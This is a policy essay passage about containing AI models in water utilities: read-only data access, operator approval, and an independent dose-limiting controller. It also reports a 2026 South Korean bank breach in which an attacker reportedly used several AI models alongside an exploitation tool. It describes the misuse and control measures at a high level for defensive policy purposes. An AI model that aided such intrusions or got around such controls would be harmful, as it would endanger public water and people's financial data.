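Suppose it tests the chlorine advice on 3,000 simulated sensor readings and finds no dangerous suggestions. The true rate of dangerous suggestions could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 percent, or about nine of the 8,760 suggestions the assistant makes each year. A replacement model from an American company with the same test result would leave the same uncertainty.

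In either case, the utility needs to limit the assistant's access by giving it a copy of the sensor data and no connection to the pumps. An operator should decide whether to follow its advice, and a separate, simple controller should block any dose outside a fixed safe range. A faulty model could still waste the operator's time, but it would be much less able to poison the town's water.

If the utility could afford only one measure, the controller would be the best choice. An origin ban would add less protection, but a utility with three employees could follow it. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States are small, and few have anyone who could evaluate a model. They also choose on price. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security "in pursuit of a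 lower front end cost". Regulators would therefore achieve more by writing the limits into the rules for plant software than by advising each utility.

### Attackers don't follow procurement rules

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The data included names, incomes and borrowing histories. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers and KB Kookmin Bank reported 119, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

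CrowdStrike concluded that the person behind the attack probably spoke Chinese and seemed to want money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that looks for network weaknesses and ways to exploit them. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker combined ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, and also ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialized skills hack easily.

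South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in 2025, but that did not stop an attacker from using its model against a bank. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not stop such an attacker either. The attack also relied partly on American products, so removing every Chinese model from the internet, even if that were possible, would have left the attacker with some tools.

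The breaches may even lead South Korea to relax its financial rules requiring banks to keep internal networks separate from the internet. This separation makes it harder for banks to use outside AI models to defend themselves, and financial authorities are considering easing the rules. If they do, banks will need access limits inside their networks to replace some of the lost protection.
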